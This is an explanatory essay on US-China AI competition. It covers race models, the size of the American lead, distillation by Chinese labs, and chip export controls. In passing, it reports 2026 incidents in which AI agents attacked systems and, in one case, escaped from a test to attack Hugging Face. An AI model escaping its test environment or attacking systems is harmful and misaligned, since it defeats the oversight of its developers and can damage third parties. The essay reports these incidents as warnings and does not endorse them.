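*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can also wait. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, at a pace that depends partly on luck. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. Choosing the powerful version improves a state's chance of coming first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

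A follower waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader. A very hostile follower with a reasonable chance of winning gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, and the leader may then take more risk too, hoping to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. If that follower catches up, the danger falls, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. So when hostility is high, a close race can be safer than one in which the follower is behind but could still win. A moderately hostile follower, however, is more dangerous after it catches up.

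Armstrong and colleagues reached a different conclusion about close races because the teams in their model cannot wait and learn. A team that is level with its rival can get ahead only by dropping precautions. In the later model, a state that is level with its rival has a fair chance of reaching a version that is both powerful and safe, so it has something to lose by acting rashly.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that competitors take more risks when they are behind. People playing a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they trailed, and they also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Governments have more at stake than players in a game and take longer to decide, so the experiment is only weak evidence about states. Still, it makes it harder to assume that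 a large American lead keeps every country cautious.

An American safety rule that costs the United States part of its lead can either raise or lower global risk. In a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, the effect depends on hostility and on how capable the follower is. If the follower is desperate and capable, letting it catch up lowers the shared risk in the model. The model also gives a case for widening the gap until the follower stops trying. The researchers warn against using these results to decide whether to help or hinder a great power. They think it may be more effective to reduce hostility, or to dissuade both sides from deploying a particularly dangerous technology.

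Their other result is that safety research can increase the risk a state takes. Suppose a state's most powerful system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so it uses a weaker one with a 5 per cent chance. If researchers lower the 30 to 15, the state may decide that the powerful system is now acceptable, and the risk it takes rises from 5 to 15 per cent. In Gan's model of laboratories, developers who speed up in response to better safety methods cancel only part of the benefit, but here the response can cancel all of it or more. This happens when the state had been holding back the more dangerous system. If it would have deployed that system anyway, making it safer reduces the risk, and states are more likely to deploy it anyway when they are very hostile to each other. Large improvements also reduce the risk if they make the powerful system safe enough.

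### What each side knows about the other

Neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure how far the other has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the Armstrong model to allow for this and for luck. The team with the higher score no longer wins for certain. Instead, its chance of winning depends on its margin and on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

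chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × margin)).

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With a margin of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent if m is 10. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work and high when everybody knows what to build.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, the likelihood that a small gain in speed settles the race, because higher decisiveness makes cutting corners more tempting. Decisiveness also affects whether the race is safer when states know each other's positions. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close drop their precautions. When decisiveness is low, the first effect is larger, so openness makes the race safer. When decisiveness is high and the states are bitter enemies, openness makes the race more dangerous. In one set of calculations,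 the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the Americans would give up, and Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into nuclear weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost.

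The space race illustrates the opposite effect. Sputnik made Soviet progress public in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Each episode fits the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one historical case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information, so the cases show how the mechanism could work but do not test it. A historian could explain the American missile programme in several other ways.

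In one extension of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, as in the 2026 incidents, where agents could attack before any race had ended. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each state's care partly benefits its rival. In another extension, autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, so a democracy cuts more corners when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. That assumption is questionable, but a government that believed it might behave in much the same way even if it were false.

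In all these models, the players cannot agree to slow the race down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that can keep to a slower pace as long as each expects the others to do so. In this model, outsiders may see what a firm has built only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rivals respond, which makes speeding up more tempting. Visibility can intensify a race between enemies, but it helps parties trying to slow down together because each can respond quickly if another speeds up. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say that information would play a different role if agreements were possible.

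### When only the first to succeed matters

The earlier sums gave two countries a 10 per cent risk each and counted both risks. Suppose instead that only the first project to succeed or fail matters, perhaps because the winner can stop everyone else. Caution then raises the chance that a more careless rival comes first, a drawback the earlier sums left out.

Suppose the leading country has a 90 per cent chance of being first and its system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Strict precautions would cut that risk to 2 per cent, but also cut the country's chance of being first to 70 per cent. Suppose also that the rival's system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk without precautions is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20, or 11 per cent. With precautions it is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20, or 7.4 per cent. The precautions reduce the total risk by about a third, even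 though they triple the rival's chance of being first.

If the rival's risk is 50 per cent, the leader's caution raises the total risk from 14 to 16.4 per cent. On these numbers, the strong form of the objection is valid, and caution makes the world less safe. This happens only when the rival's risk is above 38 per cent. If the rival's risk were 10 per cent, as the leader's was before it became cautious, the leader's caution would never be harmful, however much ground it lost. Anyone who reaches the strong conclusion this way has to believe that Chinese developers are much more dangerous than unregulated American ones.

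The effect also depends on how much of its lead the leader loses. Against the rival with a 50 per cent risk, precautions still reduce total risk as long as the leader keeps at least a 75 per cent chance of being first. It might keep that chance under a rule that delayed it by a few weeks, but might not after a two-year pause.

All of these figures measure the risk of catastrophe, but governments care about other outcomes too. In the example with the 20 per cent rival, precautions also raise the chance that the rival wins safely from 8 to 24 per cent. If the leading country considers that outcome more than about 22 per cent as bad as a catastrophe (an enmity of 0.22 in Armstrong's terms), it will prefer haste, even though haste makes a catastrophe more likely. A government could therefore have good reasons of its own to reject a slowdown, but it would be wrong to say that the slowdown would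 increase global risk.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. Amadori and colleagues use his essays, *Situational Awareness*, as one of their main sources for the dominance doctrine. The argument relies on recursive self-improvement, in which the leader's better systems would produce further improvements sooner, so any lead would keep growing. Aschenbrenner thinks a country only months ahead could then have substantially superhuman systems while its rival's were roughly human-level. He expects the resulting military advantage to be decisive even against a state with nuclear weapons.

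If that is right, coming a close second could be as bad as coming last. Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, which puts enmity close to 1. Some people might put it higher. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out enmity above 1, at which a state would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

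Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead could improve safety. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it when the danger was greatest and spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China guarantees of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology. This is an argument for getting far enough ahead to slow down at some point, so Aschenbrenner differs from people who want pacing now mainly on when to use the lead.

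### Whether racing defeats itself

The critics reply that racing uses up the time people could spend making AI safe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems stay below the level of capability it knows how to handle. Evaluations are supposed to show when the developer is about to exceed that level, and it then has to stop or slow down until its safety methods catch up. Competition makes it harder to stop. It also shortens the period researchers spend with each generation of systems, so they have learned less about safety by the time they reach any given level of capability.

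A supporter of racing could answer that a rich leader can hire more safety researchers and, before long, use AI systems to do some of the work. That may recover part of the lost time, but money cannot easily replace experience with a system that doesn't exist yet, and the AI systems would have to be trustworthy before anyone relied on their research. A better answer is that American restraint alone gives the world only as much extra time as the United States is ahead. After that, a rival that had kept going would have the most advanced systems.

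Aschenbrenner's plan to use the lead for safety later avoids some of this difficulty, but it requires caution when the race models predict the least of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be highest in the final stages of a race. A government that had spent years treating every month of its lead as vital would have to give up some of those months when it was close to winning. It would also need to recognise when to do this, and the evaluations that are supposed to identify that point may be wrong.

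Racing could also provoke the rival. The more decisive the advantage at stake, the more reason a state has to race for it, and the more reason its rival has to stop it. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have historically gone to war to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage, and that fear of this could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. They add that racing would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think, and that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. They cite *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, whose subtitle describes a race to superintelligence as "self-defeating".

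Rendall and colleagues don't think preventive war is certain. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If these doubts are justified, racing is less likely to start a war, but there is also less reason to race, because rivals could steal or neutralise the lead.

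Rendall and colleagues raise two further problems for Aschenbrenner's plan. It relies on China accepting an American safety regime or on the United States disarming China without intolerable losses, and it relies on the US government wanting a safety regime once it has won. A monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator inside the United States. A supporter of racing can reply that a Chinese monopoly would carry the same danger with fewer checks on it. That is a reason to prefer an American winner if somebody has to win, but it doesn't show that somebody has to. Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, although it may start if it believes the Americans are.

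Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the Rendall paper, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support. Of their arguments, the one about time is the hardest to rebut. If a necessary round of safety work takes six months and the leader is only three months ahead, the leader must either skip part of the work or let its rival overtake it. Aschenbrenner wanted a healthy lead so that the leader would not face this choice.

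## How far ahead the United States is, and how much delay that allows

Most measurements from 2026 that express the gap in months put the best Chinese AI models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. The objection's third premise is that rivals, above all China, can build equally dangerous systems. These measurements suggest that they can, some months later. The gap determines how long the United States could slow down before it lost first place.

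### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index. For each day since 2023, it calculated how much earlier an American model had reached the score of the best Chinese model then available. Up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Every model at the frontier in those years was American.

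In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters stay private. This closely approximates a comparison between China and the United States, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Since January, the open-weight models had been four months behind on average. That figure generously counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

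The British government's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking ability in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on narrow tasks as an Anthropic model from February. On longer attacks in simulated networks, it did about as well as an Anthropic model from November 2025. The gap was therefore four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

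In April 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of subjects and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the newest figures, a lag of six to seven months on hacking in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

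The lead can look much smaller when a new model has just come out. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had "all but erased" the American lead. It had beaten the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or program that users see. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent frontier models. Both results can be correct, because a model can be much better at front-end coding than at hacking.

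A model can also be dangerous without being the best in the world. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI had seen some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded in April 2026, in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models lag by six or seven months, an equivalent would arrive in October or November. For this kind of misuse, a lead mainly gives people warning and time to repair their software.

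### Why other measures give other answers

The widely quoted 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models is a poor measure of the American lead. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had shrunk to that level by March 2026, based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464, but the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and the percentage would change if zero were set elsewhere. On the usual formula for such ratings, the American model would win about 56 per cent of the votes between them, though voters may not notice differences that matter on very hard tasks.

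Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve public test scores. American companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch AI's four-month gap nearly eight months. The article also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them may use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

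Tests of models also leave out much of what people mean by being ahead. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports from the Stanford index that China leads in patents, publications and the installation of industrial robots, and that far fewer AI experts are now moving to the United States. Kumari cites a measurement company's data showing that some Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. A factory owner may care more about cost than about who has the best model, but the best models matter more to someone worried about the most dangerous capabilities, which appear first at the frontier.

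The American advantage looks largest in compute. According to Kumari, a White House report puts the US share of the world's compute at 74 per cent. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, a lead of several years. Parrack thinks this matters more than a lead of a few months in research, because compute also determines how many copies of an AI system a country can run. If the best Chinese model were as good as the best American one, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies.

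### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Amodei accepts that a lead of months limits pacing. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his essay as saying that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided a disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Before he wrote the essay, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he called the argument that China would "just jump ahead" if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

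The limit seems obvious, but it assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. A short calculation shows how much this matters.

Measure capability in months of full-speed progress, so that each country gains one month of capability per month when both go at full speed. The leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of full speed. A share d of the follower's pace depends on the leader's pace, because the follower copies the leader's models, reads its published research or steals its secrets. The follower therefore moves at

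(1 − d) + d × s.

The gap closes at the difference between the two speeds, which is (1 − d) × (1 − s) months of capability per month. The two countries are level after L / [(1 − d) × (1 − s)] months. In each of those months the leader falls a further 1 − s behind where it would have been at full speed, so when the follower draws level, the total delay is

L / (1 − d).

The total delay does not depend on the leader's speed, s. With a lead of six months and d = 0.5, a follower catches up with a leader that stops completely after 12 months, and the leader has given up 12 months of progress. If the leader goes at half speed instead, the follower takes 24 months to catch up, and the leader has again given up 12 months of progress. The table gives the delay in months for other values.

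| Lead | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 5.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 months | 8 | 10.7 | 16 | 32 |

Amodei's limit is the column where d is zero. But he also wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, which would achieve little unless copying speeds them up. If it does, d is above zero and democracies can slow down by more than their lead.

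The extra year or two that he would like for safety research is much longer than the US lead on most tests. A seven-month lead would allow a one-year delay if d were about 0.42, and a two-year delay if d were about 0.71. A country that wanted to still be ahead after slowing down would have less time. With a six-month lead and d = 0.5, keeping two months of that lead reduces the longest possible delay from 12 months to eight.

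Amodei therefore wants to widen the lead as well as use it. According to The Indian Express, he argues that widening it over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits with China later. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports Anthropic's claim that action on chips, cloud access and distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. That figure comes from a scenario for 2028, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in those measures.

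The measurements also don't give quite the L that the formula needs. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out that they show how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. L is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. The two are equal if both countries keep improving at the same steady pace. If the leader has recently been moving twice as fast as the follower, a measured gap of six months takes 12 months to close at the follower's pace. If the follower is about to speed up, the true lead is shorter than it looks.

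### How much of China's pace depends on America's

A stronger model's outputs are most valuable to distil when they include its step-by-step reasoning. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls this reasoning the most expensive capability to build, and found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how researchers distil leading models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models by using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

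American officials have made similar charges. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an April memorandum in which the White House's science office said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. In September, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also describes the technique as widely accepted in the industry. Neither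 reply helps much in estimating what share of Chinese progress comes from distillation, since that share could be large even if the technique is legitimate.

The most useful estimate comes from IFP, a Washington think tank, and appears in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a lead close to the one Epoch AI measured. The evidence for this is scarce (it includes DeepSeek's own experiments with distillation), and other estimates vary a good deal.

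Half of a lead does not automatically translate into half of a pace. But suppose the benefit of copying shrinks in proportion to the gap between leader and follower, and disappears when the two are level. The longest the leader can delay is then equal to the lead it would have had if nobody could copy it, about 13 months, and d is a half. If Chinese laboratories can build on what they have already copied without new American models, d is lower.

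In this simple model, stopping the copying would eventually double the lead but also reduce d to zero, so the allowable delay would stay at 13 months. Better security would still be valuable because the United States would no longer have to guess how much Chinese developers depended on it.

Distillation is only one way for Chinese developers to follow American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides behind another to avoid the wind. They can wait for American laboratories to discover which methods work, and can buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months after the Americans did. They may also steal research secrets. On this account, d could be above a half. *America First*, an essay written after the release of Kimi K3, likewise says that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere, though it calls this argument speculation.

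The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites the steady gap as further evidence of copying. The best Chinese models have been a few months behind American ones since early 2025, and the paper argues that a cycle of copying and release explains this better than independent invention does. This is weak evidence, because two countries that improved at the same rate without copying would also stay a steady distance apart.

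Other evidence suggests that d is lower. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve models only so much, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a follower that instantly understood a new method would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have less reason to do if they could copy other developers' findings.

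American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts the problem is solved. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, many of its actions take place on the customer's computer, where the company can't hide them. A Chinese laboratory can collect those actions, run the code to see whether it works, and train on the results. Chinese laboratories may therefore depend on American models most for programming, which matters both for hacking and for building better AI.

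If the new defences work, the gap should widen over the next year or so even without the United States speeding up. That would be far better evidence about d than anyone has now.

Companies could also keep training at full speed but hold finished models back for longer. ChinaTalk argues that if following the Americans saves China six months, holding models back for another six months would deprive Chinese laboratories of about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best models might hardly change. But delaying release wouldn't prevent accidents inside the laboratory, such as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test.

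### Whether the lead is worth spending

Some critics think the United States shouldn't give up any of its lead. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says a country can win the race by owning the open-weight model that everybody else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and he thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections and recalls make little sense for a model that anyone can download, so the plan would discourage American open-weight models when Chinese ones are already ahead. The Chinese model Qwen had three billion downloads in six months.

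He has a point about open-weight models, although China took the lead in them while American companies were going as fast as they could. On superintelligence, he is right that any slowdown shortens the lead if d is below 1. At d = 0.5, giving up four months of progress shortens it by two months. Whether that is too much depends on how much those four months would improve safety, so showing that the lead would shrink does not settle whether to slow down.

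Slowing down may also reduce the American lead by less than the formula suggests. ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability requires several times as much compute as the last, so a laboratory can give up much of its compute and lose relatively little ground. On IFP's figures, where a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American laboratory that had let its rival catch up could therefore pull ahead again by returning to full speed, although this advantage would shrink if China pooled its compute in one project and the Americans didn't.

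Parrack adds that working at full speed saves less time than it appears to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. He also warns that the United States cannot rely on any of its lead while a foreign government could steal a model's weights. A successful theft could reduce the lead to nearly zero overnight, so the first months of a slowdown may be best used to improve security.

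A remaining objection is that the lead is too short for useful safety work. If L is four months and d is zero, the United States can delay by four months before it loses its lead. That might be enough time to repair a faulty test environment or train inspectors, but it is unlikely to be enough to work out how to control systems more capable than their makers, and no estimate of d is firm enough to count on much more. This is a good argument against relying on unilateral pacing alone, but four months would still have some value, especially since Amodei expects a dangerous swarm of agents in as little as six to 12 months.

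A third group doubts that a small lead would be decisive. Bauschard asks what a country would be leading in, since one might have the best model while another had more robots, factories and working drones. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares AI with electricity, which changed armies over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. If AI spreads that slowly, losing a few months at the frontier would do little harm, and Amodei's limit would matter much less.

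The comparison with electricity is weakest if AI can speed up its own development, because electricity could not design better generators. According to CNAS, MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped with its own training. Even if AI can speed up its own development, Bauschard would ask whether a Chinese advantage was large and durable enough to change what one side could do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair.

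## Chip export controls as a check on rivals

The further ahead the United States is, the longer it can slow AI development without being overtaken. Chip export controls can lengthen its lead and, unlike an agreement, don't require China's consent. But they depend on help from other countries, because no country makes advanced AI chips entirely by itself.

### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

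Chipmaking starts with design. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, with specialised software mainly from American firms. It has no chip factories of its own.

A chip factory needs lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's pattern onto a silicon disc. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. Chinese factories can print fairly fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

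Fabricating a chip takes months and hundreds of steps. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Samsung in South Korea can make some of them, and SMIC, the best Chinese manufacturer, is several years behind.

The processor also needs a constant supply of data. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor, so data travels only a short distance. Without enough of this memory, a fast processor is idle much of the time. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make almost all of the best high-bandwidth memory.

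Finally, other companies build the finished chips into servers, and a data centre connects thousands of them and supplies electricity and cooling. The people who use the chips can be in another country.

China can't make the best AI chips if it lacks any one of these inputs and has no substitute, so the United States doesn't have to block them all. But every supplier of a blocked input has to cooperate. If two of the three memory makers refuse to sell but the third agrees, the control fails, which makes denial a weakest-link good among the suppliers. The United States partly solves this problem by claiming authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC, for example, needs American permission for some of its sales because its factories depend on American equipment.

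### Four years of tightening and loosening

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. The United States acted alone, and Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* predicted that the controls' long-term effect would depend greatly on whether the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan introduced similar ones.

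The first rules covered powerful chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower connections, which put them just outside the rules. In October 2023 BIS stopped testing for connection speed and instead tested for performance density, roughly the processing power in a given area of chip. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop resale to China, and restricted more chipmaking equipment, apparently to match new Japanese and Dutch limits. BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

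In its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate the world's chip supply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the rationing system the Allies used in the First World War. A group of close allies could buy almost freely, countries under American arms embargoes (including China) could buy nothing, and dozens of others, such as India and Poland, had national caps. The American chip industry's association, SIA (2025), complained that the rule covered a vast range of mainstream products and risked undermining American leadership. Its members have a commercial interest in selling chips, but American allies also objected, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*.

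The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. This created an opening for Chinese firms to get chips outside China, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). BIS closed it with guidance issued on 31 May 2026. The guidance confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

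Policy on sales to China itself changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. It reversed that decision in July, and Nvidia agreed the following month to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, Trump announced that China could also have the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January by providing for case-by-case review of applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in the announcement that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

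### Renting what one cannot buy

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as demand in China collapsed. Data centres there could serve Chinese customers over the internet without any chip entering China. Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the model that briefly seemed to erase the American lead, on servers in Thailand. Ryan Fedasiuk, of the Foundation for American Innovation, attributes this claim to the White House in the Hindustan Times article *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

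A US rule against this practice, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and has four main parts.

- Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, in any foreign country, needs a licence if they know that it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.
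- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the required reports reach BIS.
- Factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in a restricted country falls outside the controls.
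- The Diffusion Rule, which nobody ever enforced, formally disappears.

A "significant" amount is more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed more than twice as much without a licence. Splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS counts linked data centres together. If a data centre refuses to answer questions about its customers, the exporter has to assume a violation.

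The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its authority, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it that authority, but Congress has not passed the bill. A court might decide that BIS has taken a power that only Congress could give it.

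According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that America can't pause because China won't, and his department has now helped write a rule intended to slow China down without its agreement.

### How much compute the controls deny

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. The newsletter's April estimate was more than a third, which it revised after building a new model of Chinese compute, so neither estimate is very reliable. Rented chips matter disproportionately for frontier models because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Among clusters large enough for frontier training, ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third, the equivalent of about 1.2 million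 H100s and roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Those figures imply that China has about 3.6 million H100s' worth of compute suitable for frontier work. Parrack estimates the American lead in compute at nine to one, and IFP puts it at 16 to one for the leading laboratories. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had expected Chinese technology companies to double the data centre capacity they lease overseas, to nearly four gigawatts by 2029. American capacity should reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

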